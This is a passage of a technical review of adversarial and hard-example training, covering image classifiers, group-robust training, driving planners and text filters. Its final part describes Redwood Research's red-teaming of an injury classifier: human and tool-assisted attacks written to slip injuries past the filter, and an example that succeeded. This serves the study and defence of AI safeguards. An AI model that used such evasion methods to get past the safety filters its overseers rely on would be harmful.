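where x₀ is the clean image, x the attacked one and g the gradient of the loss at x. The measure is zero when every pixel is already at its limit in the direction that raises the loss. Training stops each attack once c falls below a threshold, which starts at 0.5 and declines to zero by epoch 100 of 120. This gave 85.0 percent clean accuracy and 48.7 percent under 20-step PGD, so it gained 2.9 points of robustness over standard adversarial training and lost 2.3 points of clean accuracy.

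A simpler schedule, with one-step attacks for the first 20 epochs and PGD afterwards, also significantly improved final robustness. Kurakin and colleagues found no such benefit from starting with clean images on ImageNet, but they never moved on to strong attacks.

### A separate budget for each image

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) argue in *Instance adaptive adversarial training* that a budget of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images and too small for others. Their example is a photograph of a bird that a change of less than 8/255 can turn into an image of a deer. A network that labels every image in that range a bird must misclassify some deer. A clear photograph of a deer can withstand much larger changes.

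The deer near the bird is not in the training set, so the example does not conflict with the wide gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between training images.

Instance-adaptive training searches for a suitable budget as follows:

1. For about ten epochs, attack every image with the same budget.
2. After that, attack each image with slightly more than its budget from the previous epoch. If the network still classifies it correctly, raise the budget.
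3. If the network fails, try the old budget. Keep it if the network now succeeds, and lower it otherwise.
4. Average the result with the old budget, so that it changes gradually, and train on the image attacked within the new budget.

If the network misclassifies an image without an attack, it trains on the clean version. The table shows results under 1,000-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
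|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 94.2% | 0% |
| ResNet-18 | Fixed budget | 83.2% | 42.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Instance-adaptive | 87.3% | 41.2% |
| WideResNet-32-10 | Ordinary | 95.5% | 0% |
| WideResNet-32-10 | Fixed budget | 86.9% | 44.8% |
| WideResNet-32-10 | Instance-adaptive | 91.3% | 46.5% |

The larger network improved on both measures, although another table in the same paper gives its clean accuracy as 90.7 percent. However, accuracy against attacks built on a separately trained copy fell from 62.8 to 58.2 percent.

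On ImageNet, ResNet-152 trained with the method reached 67.4 percent clean accuracy, compared with 57.3 percent when trained at a fixed 16/255. Its accuracy under attack was also higher at 4/255 (66.0 versus 56.8 percent) but lower at 16/255 (27.9 versus 40.4 percent).

### Stopping an attack soon after it succeeds

Zhang and colleagues keep one budget for all images but end each attack early. They argue that a full-strength attack can change an image so much that its features inside the network fall among those of clean images from another class. The network then has to assign different labels to images with almost the same features.

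Friendly adversarial training checks the network's prediction after every PGD step. Once the prediction is wrong, the attack continues for τ more steps and stops. If τ = 1 and the network first misclassifies the image after step 3, it trains on the image from step 4. If the network never misclassifies the image, it trains on the image from the last permitted step.

This creates a curriculum without a fixed schedule. Early in training, a few steps are enough to fool the network. As it becomes more robust, the attacks need more steps and so become stronger. Stopping early also saves computation. Raising τ above 2 continued to lower clean accuracy but hardly improved robustness.

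The next table shows accuracy under 20-step PGD and under an attack by Carlini and Wagner that uses a different loss. The test budget is always 8/255. The first three rows use WideResNet-32-10 and the others use WideResNet-34-10.

| Training method | Training budget | Clean | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 8/255 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Friendly | 8/255 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
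| Friendly | 16/255 | 87.0% | 49.9% | 48.7% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 8/255 | 84.9% | 56.6% | 54.5% |
| Friendly TRADES | 8/255 | 86.6% | 56.0% | 54.3% |
| Friendly TRADES | 16/255 | 84.4% | 57.1% | 54.4% |

With standard adversarial training, stopping early gained 2 points of clean accuracy at the same robustness, or 2 to 4 points of robustness at nearly the same clean accuracy. With TRADES, the larger training budget mostly traded clean accuracy against robustness. Zhang and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that a network can become robust without compromising its performance on clean images. The ordinary WideResNet-32-10 that Balaji and colleagues trained had 95.5 percent clean accuracy, so friendly training recovered only about a quarter of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

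### Weaker attacks near the decision boundary

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) begins with an experiment on boundary images, which the network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Attacking these images weakly during training, or not at all, hardly changed the final robustness of a ResNet-18, and weak attacks improved its clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the remaining images greatly reduced robustness.

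Their method therefore first attacks every image with a budget of 0.8/255. It trains on the weakly attacked image if that fools the network, and otherwise on the image attacked with the full 8/255.

The loss also includes a consistency term. Random cropping and flipping produce two versions of each image, which are both attacked and then blended. The term rewards the network for matching its output on this blend to the same blend of its outputs on the two unattacked versions. This is meant to make the network's output change smoothly as the input changes, instead of staying fixed until it suddenly switches class.

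The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training method | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 82.9% / 46.7% | 87.5% / 51.0% |
| TRADES | 79.7% / 47.6% | 85.4% / 51.9% |
| Cons-AT | 83.4% / 47.7% | 86.9% / 50.8% |
| Robust Alignment | 83.7% / 47.9% | 87.5% / 51.8% |

Cons-AT is an earlier method that rewards similar outputs on two attacked versions of an image. On ResNet-18, Robust Alignment beat it by only 0.3 and 0.2 points, about as much as results vary between runs. Wang and colleagues also added their method to ReBAT, a stronger baseline, on a variant of ResNet-18. Clean accuracy rose from 82.1 to 82.8 percent and robust accuracy from 50.7 to 51.7 percent.

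### What hard images contribute

Researchers disagree about whether fragile images should get more or less weight in training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) gives them more by multiplying a stability term like the one in TRADES by 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class under attack.

In *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how different training images affect clean and robust accuracy. They scored each image by a running average of p over the epochs. The 30 percent with the lowest scores were often hard even for people to recognise, while the 30 percent with the highest scores had clear, typical features. They then changed the TRADES weights for one group at a time.

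Putting more weight on the ordinary loss for low-scoring images clearly raised clean accuracy, but robustness declined late in training. The same change for high-scoring images had little effect. Lowering the weight of the robustness term on low-scoring images raised clean accuracy with the least loss of robustness, while raising it on high-scoring images improved robustness with the least loss of clean accuracy. Ge and colleagues therefore rank the images by score and increase the robustness weight steadily from the lowest to the highest.

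*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by removing images. The paper measures difficulty by how often the network misclassifies an image during training. Its tests use a WideResNet-28-10 and Adaptive Auto Attack, a strong attack that adapts its starting points to the network.

| Training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
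|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 images | 87.2% | 51.8% |
| Without the easiest 10,000 | 87.3% | 49.7% |
| Without the hardest 10,000 | 84.7% | 53.4% |

The hard images therefore raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.6 points. Networks seem to memorise these images during adversarial training. They reached up to 100 percent robust accuracy on the hardest 5,000 images after training on them, and 0 percent without training on them. The 0 percent is partly expected, because Lee and colleagues chose images that networks tend to fail on. Training on only 10,000 images gives better evidence. With the hardest 10,000, ordinary training reached 77.6 percent clean accuracy, but adversarial training reached only 19.9 percent clean accuracy and a below-chance 8.7 percent robust accuracy. With the easiest 10,000, adversarial training reached 61.6 percent clean and 39.6 percent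 robust accuracy.

Lee and colleagues explain this with a variant of the task of Tsipras and colleagues. Normal inputs have a reliable feature, and hard inputs have a detail that the network can memorise instead. The detail is strong in training images but weak in new ones, where its mean is βη, less than the attacker's budget ε. After adversarial training on m normal and n hard examples, a linear classifier's accuracy on new hard inputs is

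$$P(wz + by > 0), \qquad w = \frac{n}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}$$

where y is the label (+1 or −1), b is a constant, and z is a random number with variance 1. The mean of z is βη on clean inputs and βη − ε under attack. Suppose βη = 0.5, ε = 1, b = 0.5 and m = 90. Increasing n from 10 to 30 raises clean accuracy on new hard inputs from 50 to 56 percent and lowers robust accuracy from 50 to 44 percent. On normal inputs, both accuracies fall.

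This result depends on the constant b. If b is zero, which is the natural choice when the two classes are symmetric and equally common, changing n only rescales the classifier's output, and both accuracies stay the same. The model therefore explains the experiments less well than the theorems suggest.

Lee and colleagues keep hard images but soften their labels. An image labelled "cat" with full certainty might become mostly "cat", with the rest spread over the other classes, and the hardest images get the softest labels. This gave 87.1 percent clean and 54.0 percent robust accuracy, a gain of 2.2 points in robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Softening all labels equally gained only 0.2 points.

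### Whether the tradeoff curve moves

A fair test of friendly training also compares it with TRADES at other weights. With a weight of 1, plain TRADES had 88.6 percent clean accuracy and 49.1 percent under 20-step PGD. On a plot of clean accuracy against PGD accuracy, that result is above the straight line between the two friendly networks in the table. The TRADES network was slightly deeper, but the comparison gives little reason to think that friendly training improves on the best existing trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

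Balaji and colleagues plot a curve of clean against robust accuracy for standard adversarial training, using eight fixed budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Instance-adaptive training lies above this curve, with or without the initial period of equal budgets. Ge and colleagues plot curves for the old and new versions of two methods, one of them TRADES, and the new curves are higher on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their TRADES curves on CIFAR-10 cover only about 1.5 points of robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues vary τ and the training budget but plot clean and robust accuracy separately. Cai, Wang and Lee, each with colleagues, mainly compare individual networks.

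Both sets of tradeoff curves use PGD, which may exaggerate the improvement. On house numbers, softening the labels of hard images raised accuracy by 23.7 points under PGD but by only 6.8 under Adaptive Auto Attack. Wang and colleagues list CIFAR-10 results for other methods. MMA, which also adapts the budget to each image, has 85.5 percent clean accuracy but only 37.2 percent under AutoAttack. GAIRAT, which gives boundary images more weight, has 78.7 and 37.7 percent. Both are less accurate under AutoAttack than standard adversarial training with parameters averaged over the run, which has 83.5 and 49.9 percent.

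Ge and colleagues used AutoAttack to test networks trained with one-step attacks. Varying the attack strength by image raised the clean accuracy of one method, FastAT, from 76.1 to 89.2 percent and lowered its robust accuracy from 38.9 to 37.3 percent. The gain in clean accuracy is large, but they had to stop training the baseline early, before its robustness collapsed. For GradAlign, which already prevents that collapse, clean accuracy rose by 0.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.2.

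## Rare natural cases: minority groups and difficult driving scenes

Edge cases can compete with ordinary inputs even though nobody is attacking the model. Extra weight on a rare group may improve it greatly and make everything else slightly worse, and the average barely registers either change. Suppose a group makes up 5 percent of inputs and gains 20 points of accuracy, while the other 95 percent lose 1 point:

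$$0.05 \times 20 - 0.95 \times 1 = +0.05$$

The average rises by 0.05 points. If the common inputs lost 1.1 points, the average would fall. The same gain offsets a smaller loss when the group is rarer. For a group with 1 percent of inputs, a gain of 20 points offsets a loss of only 0.2 points elsewhere.

### Training for the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured both sides of this trade-off. For their Waterbirds dataset, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95 percent of waterbirds appear over water and 95 percent of landbirds over land. A network can do well by relying on the background, but it will fail on the exceptions. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. The researchers also trained networks to recognise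 blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g} \, L(\theta, x, y)$$

Here P_g is the distribution of examples in group g. The objective in adversarial training also contains a maximum, but over changes to an image. Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, but not for new inputs.

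Training keeps a weight for each group, and the weights add up to 1. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw an example and compute its loss.
2. Multiply its group's weight by an amount that grows exponentially with the loss, then rescale all the weights.
3. Update the network, scaling the step by the group's weight.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0. With a step size of 0.1, one update for each group changes the weights to 0.48 and 0.52. Groups with persistently high losses gradually dominate training. The bookkeeping adds less than 5 percent to the training time.

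This may achieve little with a large network, which can fit every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, leaving no worst group to improve, and the failures appear only on new images. Sagawa and colleagues therefore used strong regularisation to stop the network from fitting the training set perfectly. They either raised the usual penalty on large parameters by a factor of 1,000 or more, or stopped training after one epoch. The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy on test images.

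| Dataset | Regularisation | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | One epoch | 93.8% / 6.7% | 93.2% / 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8% / 41.1% | 94.7% / 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 95.8% / 37.8% | 93.5% / 86.7% |
| CelebA | One epoch | 94.6% / 25.0% | 91.8% / 88.3% |

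On CelebA, group DRO made no difference to the worst group until Sagawa and colleagues added regularisation. They describe the Waterbirds result the same way, but there the worst group gained 17 points even with standard settings. Regularisation lowered the worst group's accuracy under ordinary training, because a network that cannot fit every image fails first on the rare ones.

Models still overfit more on small groups. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds about 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6 to 90.5 percent, and average accuracy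 fell from 96.6 to 93.7 percent. With C = 4, performance improved on the small groups but worsened on the large ones.

After each method was tuned, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7 to 91.4 percent and lowered average accuracy from 97.0 to 93.5 percent. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8 to 88.9 percent and the average fell from 94.9 to 92.9 percent. Blond men make up 0.85 percent of the CelebA images, so if they were the worst group both times, their 41-point gain added only about 0.35 points to the average. Accuracy on all other images must then have fallen by about 2.4 points.

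Whether that exchange is good depends on how common the rare cases will be in use. The Waterbirds test set shows each type of bird equally often on land and on water, and Sagawa and colleagues reweighted the results to match the skewed training set. In a place where waterbirds often stand on land, the same network could have higher average accuracy than the ordinary one.

The groups do not have to be exactly right. In one test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a lipstick label and added four irrelevant attributes, which produced 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9 percent, compared with 86.7 percent with the correct groups and 37.8 percent with ordinary training.

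### Balancing the data

Sagawa and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy, showing the network each group equally often. On CelebA, this gave the same average accuracy as group DRO but a lower worst-group accuracy, 83.3 percent. On Waterbirds, its average accuracy was 1.6 points higher than group DRO's, but its worst-group accuracy was 3.4 points lower.

Fixed weights cannot always reproduce the group DRO solution. Suppose a network can end training in one of three states. In the first, group A has a loss of 0 and group B a loss of 1. In the second, these losses are reversed, and in the third, both groups have a loss of 0.6. Group DRO selects the third state because its worst group loss is lowest. But for any group weights that sum to 1, one of the first two states has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so weighted training never selects the third, whose weighted loss is always 0.6. Sagawa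 and colleagues give a similar example and prove that suitable weights exist when the loss is convex, but the loss of a deep network is not convex.

In practice, balancing often does about as well. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared two ways to balance the data in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Resampling draws from every group with equal probability, so rare images appear many times. Subsampling discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds. They also tested two text datasets, CivilComments (online comments to classify as toxic or not) and MultiNLI (pairs of sentences that may contradict each other).

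| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| Resampling | 87.6% | 84.3% | 72.0% | 69.6% |
| Subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 71.8% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 69.9% | 78.0% |

The figures are worst-group accuracies. On the first three datasets, the differences between the last three methods are within the variation between runs. Subsampling was also about seven times as fast as group DRO and depended much less on regularisation. With only weak regularisation, its worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average, compared with 12 for resampling and 10.3 for group DRO. Resampling keeps all the common images, so a large network can still learn the shortcut and memorise the exceptions. Subsampling removes most of the images that make the shortcut useful.

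MultiNLI is the exception. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction in this dataset, which models can use as a shortcut, but only about 7 percent of the training pairs contain such a word. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic here because it discards a lot of useful data to remove a minor problem.

The ordinary networks in this comparison reached 79.7 percent accuracy on CelebA's worst group, compared with 47.8 percent for those of Sagawa and colleagues. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of training settings for each method and chose the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images. Careful tuning alone may therefore provide much of the improvement that Sagawa and colleagues credit to group DRO. Group labels mattered most for choosing the settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose them by average accuracy instead, every method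 lost at least 10 points on its worst group. They do not report average accuracies, so it is unclear whether subsampling protects ordinary performance as well as group DRO does.

### Choosing driving scenes by difficulty

Driving data are even more lopsided. Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) used more than 14,000 hours of driving from the self-driving car company Waymo in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*. In about half of a random sample, the car was the only moving road user. The researchers wanted to train a planner, the part of the system that decides where the car goes, mainly on harder scenes.

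Nobody had labelled the scenes by difficulty, so Bronstein and colleagues trained a separate model to predict it. Waymo routinely replays recorded scenes in simulation with planners still in development, and the difficulty model learned from these simulations to predict which scenes lead to a collision or near miss. The researchers used its scores to sort over 5 million ten-second scenes into ten equal groups, and trained a new planner to imitate the recorded driving.

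They compared several ways of choosing scenes:

- The random planner used a random tenth of the data.
- The hardest-only planner used the most difficult tenth.
- The score-weighted planner drew about 57 percent of its scenes from the most difficult tenth throughout training.
- The scheduled planner started with equal shares of all ten groups and shifted towards harder ones. By the end, about 35 percent of its scenes came from the most difficult tenth and about 1 percent from the easiest.

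The test used 20,000 scenes drawn at random from ordinary driving. Route failure means leaving the planned road, and progress is the distance covered along the route relative to the recorded driver's. Overall failure also includes driving off the road.

| Training scenes | Share of data | Collisions | Route failures | Progress | Overall failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1.46% | 1.38% | 81.2% | 3.33% |
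| Random | 10% | 1.50% | 1.34% | 81.1% | 3.28% |
| Easiest only | 10% | 4.15% | 1.14% | 81.9% | 5.91% |
| Hardest only | 10% | 1.23% | 1.33% | 78.0% | 3.10% |
| Hardest only | 1% | 1.39% | 1.53% | 79.4% | 3.66% |
| Score-weighted | 10% | 1.17% | 1.35% | 80.7% | 3.07% |
| Scheduled | 10% | 1.25% | 1.19% | 80.5% | 2.92% |
| Hardest and easiest | 20% | 1.28% | 1.18% | 80.0% | 2.94% |

Training on a random tenth of the data worked as well as training on all of it, so most ordinary scenes added nothing. Bronstein and colleagues report that the scheduled planner reduced collisions by 15 percent and improved route adherence by 14 percent in relative terms, or about 0.2 percentage points each. The change in route adherence is within the measurement uncertainty.

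The hardest-only planner looks acceptable on average, but its results depended on how hard the test scene was. On the hardest scenes, it had far fewer collisions than the random planner. On easy scenes it was no better or worse, and it left the route or the road especially often. The score-weighted planner had the same weakness. Adding the easiest tenth of the data to the hardest tenth largely fixed this, although it doubled the training data. The planner trained on the hardest 1 percent had slightly fewer collisions than the random planner but did worse on every other measure.

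Caution may also slow a car down. Bronstein and colleagues repeated the test in busier scenes where other vehicles reacted to the planner. The score-weighted planner failed in fewer scenes than the random planner (2.1 percent versus 3.1 percent), but it also made less progress (75.5 percent versus 84.6 percent).

Another experiment separated how often hard scenes appear from how much they count in training. Bronstein and colleagues used the planner's losses to choose which groups of scenes to sample, and soon at least 75 percent of the training scenes came from the hardest tenth. When every sampled scene counted equally, the collision rate was 1.06 percent, the lowest of any planner. When they scaled down the loss on over-sampled scenes to restore each group's natural weight, the rate rose to 1.99 percent, worse than with random sampling. Sampling hard scenes more often therefore helped only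 when those scenes also carried more total weight.

### Whether difficulty depends on the planner

The difficulty scores came from other planners, and Bronstein and colleagues take the scores' success as a sign that some scenes are inherently difficult. *PAD* (2026) objects that a scene's rarity and difficulty cannot establish how much it will help a particular planner.

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this objection. Its scenes are adversarial because a search steers another vehicle to make one specific planner crash. A solver then looks for a safe escape to use as the correct answer in training, and the researchers discard scenes that have none. They generated 50 scenes for each of two planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. Repeated eight times, these scenes made up about 13.6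 percent of the training examples, and the rest came from nuScenes, a dataset of ordinary driving.

For comparison, they trained the planners on 50 scenes of three other kinds. The table gives the collision rate in a simulator of dangerous situations, then in ordinary nuScenes driving.

| Added scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None (original planner) | 28.0% / 0.094% | 37.5% / 0.079% |
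| Recovery from the car's own deviations | 23.8% / 0.114% | 34.7% / 0.090% |
| Scripted hazards | 17.9% / 0.116% | 34.3% / 0.095% |
| Near misses not aimed at a planner | 19.1% / 0.135% | 38.8% / 0.080% |
| Attacks on this planner | 12.2% / 0.088% | 19.2% / 0.071% |

With the same number of hard scenes, the targeted attacks gave the largest safety gain and were the only kind that did not raise collisions in ordinary scenes. The differences in ordinary-scene collisions are small compared with the variation between runs. The average distance between SparseDrive's planned path and the human driver's also rose slightly, from 0.61 to 0.67 metres. Seyam and colleagues did not fine-tune a planner on ordinary scenes alone, so some of these changes could come from the additional training.

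Training DiffusionDrive on the scenes built against SparseDrive lowered its collision rate only to 30.8 percent, instead of 19.2 percent. How difficult a scene is therefore depends at least partly on the planner. This is consistent with the results of Bronstein and colleagues, because a general score can find useful scenes without finding the best ones.

A curriculum can also adapt as the planner improves. Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, trained planners by trial and error in simulation. One of their methods ranks each scene by p(1 − p), where p is the share of simulated vehicles that reach their goals. The score is highest, at 0.25, when half succeed, and falls to 0.09 when 90 percent or 10 percent do. The method therefore favours scenes at the edge of the planner's ability over the very hardest ones.

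With 1,000 training scenes, planners trained on Koprulu and colleagues' curricula reached 99 percent success on unseen scenes a billion simulation steps earlier than planners trained with uniform sampling, and in 77 percent less time. Uniform sampling still scored higher on measures of how closely the vehicles' use of the road resembled human driving. Koprulu and colleagues point out that the reward covered only reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. A planner can therefore improve on everything it is rewarded for while driving less like a human.

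### Uneven losses across classes

Adversarial training can also harm some kinds of ordinary input much more than others. A loss of 2 points averaged over ten equally common classes could mean a loss of 2 points in every class, or of 20 points in one class and none in the others.

Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, measured the error in each of ImageNet's thousand classes. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 for ten more epochs on images attacked with ten PGD steps. They also tested a version with label augmentation, which assigns 3 percent of each attacked image's label to an extra "attacked" category and leaves the rest on the true class.

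| Training | Average clean error | Standard deviation across classes | Error under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.9% | 15.7 points | 94.1% |
| Adversarial | 32.2% | 17.8 points | 70.3% |
| Adversarial, label augmentation | 26.7% | 16.8 points | 32.7% |

Adversarial training added its 11.3 points of error unevenly across classes, since an equal increase in every class would have left the standard deviation unchanged, and it rose by 2.1 points. The added error must therefore have a standard deviation of at least 2.1 points across classes. That figure could be much larger, because big losses in previously easy classes can leave the overall spread almost unchanged. Most of the inequality between classes, however, existed before adversarial training.

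Label augmentation recovered about half of the lost clean accuracy and half of the added spread, but its robustness is doubtful. Its accuracy under attack was 67.3 percent (32.7 percent error), which is higher than the much larger Swin-L achieves under AutoAttack at about half the perturbation budget. Amerehi and Healy tested only with PGD, the attack they used in training. Levi and Kontorovich's method, which gives attacked examples separate classes, also looked strong under PGD but did much worse under AutoAttack.

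The gaps are larger when the images are attacked. *GF-Score* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Benz and colleagues in which robust accuracy differed by more than 30 points between classes. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) reviews earlier work suggesting that stronger attacks during training widen the gaps. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) adjusts the class weights during adversarial training to raise the accuracy of the worst class, much as Sagawa and colleagues do with groups.

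## Text classifiers trained on examples written to fool them

Attacks on text are harder to automate than attacks on images, because changing a word can change the correct answer and programs often cannot detect when this happens. Developers therefore often pay people to write adversarial examples. These examples are expensive, so a training set usually contains few of them.

### A filter for injuries in stories

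In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a classifier to detect injuries in fiction. A language model reads three sentences of a fan-fiction story and writes a fourth. If the new sentence seems to introduce an injury or reveal that an earlier one was worse than expected, the classifier rejects it and the language model writes another. The researchers used injuries to stand in for catastrophic behaviour by a future AI system, so they wanted the classifier to miss almost none.

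The baseline classifier learned from 166,210 snippets, each consisting of three sentences and a continuation. People labelled every snippet, and the researchers treated "unsure" as an injury. They then attacked the classifier in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote snippets that they believed contained an injury but to which the classifier gave a score below 5 percent. This produced 1,492 training snippets.
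2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' snippets. The researchers kept paraphrases that the classifier accepted and had people label them, which added 12,514.
3. Contractors edited injurious snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. This added 4,904.

After each round, Ziegler and colleagues replaced ordinary snippets in the training set with an equal number of new ones and trained a new classifier. The set stayed at 166,210 snippets, and by the end about 11 percent of them came from attacks. People had labelled only about a third of these as injurious, and the classifier had been right to accept most of the others, so snippets that had fooled it made up only about 4 percent of the set. Repeating injurious snippets up to five times during training gave them more weight.

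The researchers also had to choose a cutoff score above which the classifier rejects a sentence. A lower cutoff catches more injuries but rejects more harmless sentences, which could make the stories worse. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022), Ziegler said they needed to measure this loss of quality because a classifier could otherwise reject everything. They asked people to compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones and counted ties as half a win. They used the lowest cutoff at which they could be confident that the filtered sentences won at least 48 percent of comparisons. The resulting cutoffs were all about 0.2 percent.

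The table shows results on 100,033 new snippets from ordinary stories, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The last column comes from a separate comparison on 5,000 prompts.

| Training data | Injuries missed | Harmless snippets rejected | Filtered sentence preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| With manual attacks | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| With paraphrases added | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
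| With tool-assisted rewrites added | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

Robustness improved without a clear drop in performance on ordinary stories. Contractors using the tool took an average of 13 minutes to find a successful attack on the baseline classifier and 26 minutes on the final one. Without the tool, they took 20 minutes on the baseline and 44 on the final classifier.

### Why a small cost would be hard to see

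The baseline missed so few injuries that the test could not reliably detect a change. If adversarial training had doubled the expected number of misses from two to four, a test of this size would still have found two or fewer about 24 percent of the time. The test could not have shown an improvement convincingly either, since a classifier expected to miss two injuries would miss none about 14 percent of the time.

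With so few misses, the result also depends on how people label a handful of ambiguous sentences. The four classifiers missed four different snippets between them, and the researchers considered only one of these clearly injurious. One of the final classifier's misses was a remark that a character "didn't look so good" at an earlier meeting, which could mean he had been drunk. The first two people to label each test snippet disagreed on 391 snippets, far more than the classifiers missed.

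The preference scores are weak evidence of whether adversarial training harms performance on ordinary cases, because the researchers chose each cutoff to keep output quality close to 50 percent. A worse classifier could have similar output quality but miss more injuries at its cutoff. Rejections of harmless snippets, the counterpart of over-refusal in a chatbot, are more informative because they number in the tens of thousands. The rejection rate rose by 2.3 points after two rounds and then fell below the baseline, so it shows no consistent harm. Some of these changes could come from slight differences in the cutoffs, or from the researchers training 25 versions of each classifier and keeping the best.

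Cutoffs of up to 10 percent, at which all the classifiers missed many more injuries, provide better evidence. The adversarially trained classifiers still did not perform noticeably worse than the baseline, so a large loss on ordinary stories is unlikely, although a small one is possible.

### Redwood's later assessment

Redwood Research first announced the results as progress but later added a note calling the announcement's tone "overly positive". Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the project had fallen well short of its aim. Adversarial training had neither reduced the failure rate on random stories nor eliminated blatant failures. A colleague took about 40 minutes to find a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10 percent chance of containing an injury, low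 enough to pass the filter.

The classifier had also learned little from the attacks. At an ordinary cutoff of 50 percent, it labelled more than 99 percent of held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although most contained injuries. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising signs of the contractors' attacks and giving those texts slightly higher injury scores. At the very low cutoff, a slightly higher score could be enough to reject a text even if the classifier had not recognised the injury.

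A less encouraging explanation for the lack of a visible drop in clean performance is that training may have changed the classifier too little to do much harm. Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network also lost little clean accuracy but remained vulnerable to stronger attacks. Ziegler attributed the limited effect on the classifier to the small amount of data and the model's size (304 million parameters). Giving the human-written attacks three to five times as much weight had almost no effect in an informal test, so their low share of the training data was probably not the main problem.

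### Questions written to fool a model

Ordinary performance changed much more in the randomised experiment reported in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021). Workers wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages and marked the words that answered them. The researchers randomly assigned some workers to fool one of two models, BERT or ELECTRA, and the rest to write questions without seeing a model's answers. Workers trying to fool a model earned a bonus for each success.

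Kaushik and colleagues then built three training sets with equal numbers of questions about each passage. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT, the second contained a random selection of questions written to fool it, successful or not, and the third contained ordinary questions. Comparing the first two shows the effect of keeping only successful attacks.

The table gives results for a third model, RoBERTa, trained with and without 23,100 original questions. Each new set has about 11,300 questions. Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the correct words.

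| Training questions | Original test | Questions that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|
| 23,100 original | 73.5% | 7.3% |
| 11,300 original | 70.6% | 4.5% |
| New ordinary | 51.0% | 42.9% |
| All attempts | 50.6% | 48.0% |
| Successful attacks | 41.4% | 49.2% |
| Original and new ordinary | 73.0% | 41.5% |
| Original and all attempts | 72.8% | 47.6% |
| Original and successful attacks | 72.6% | 49.5% |

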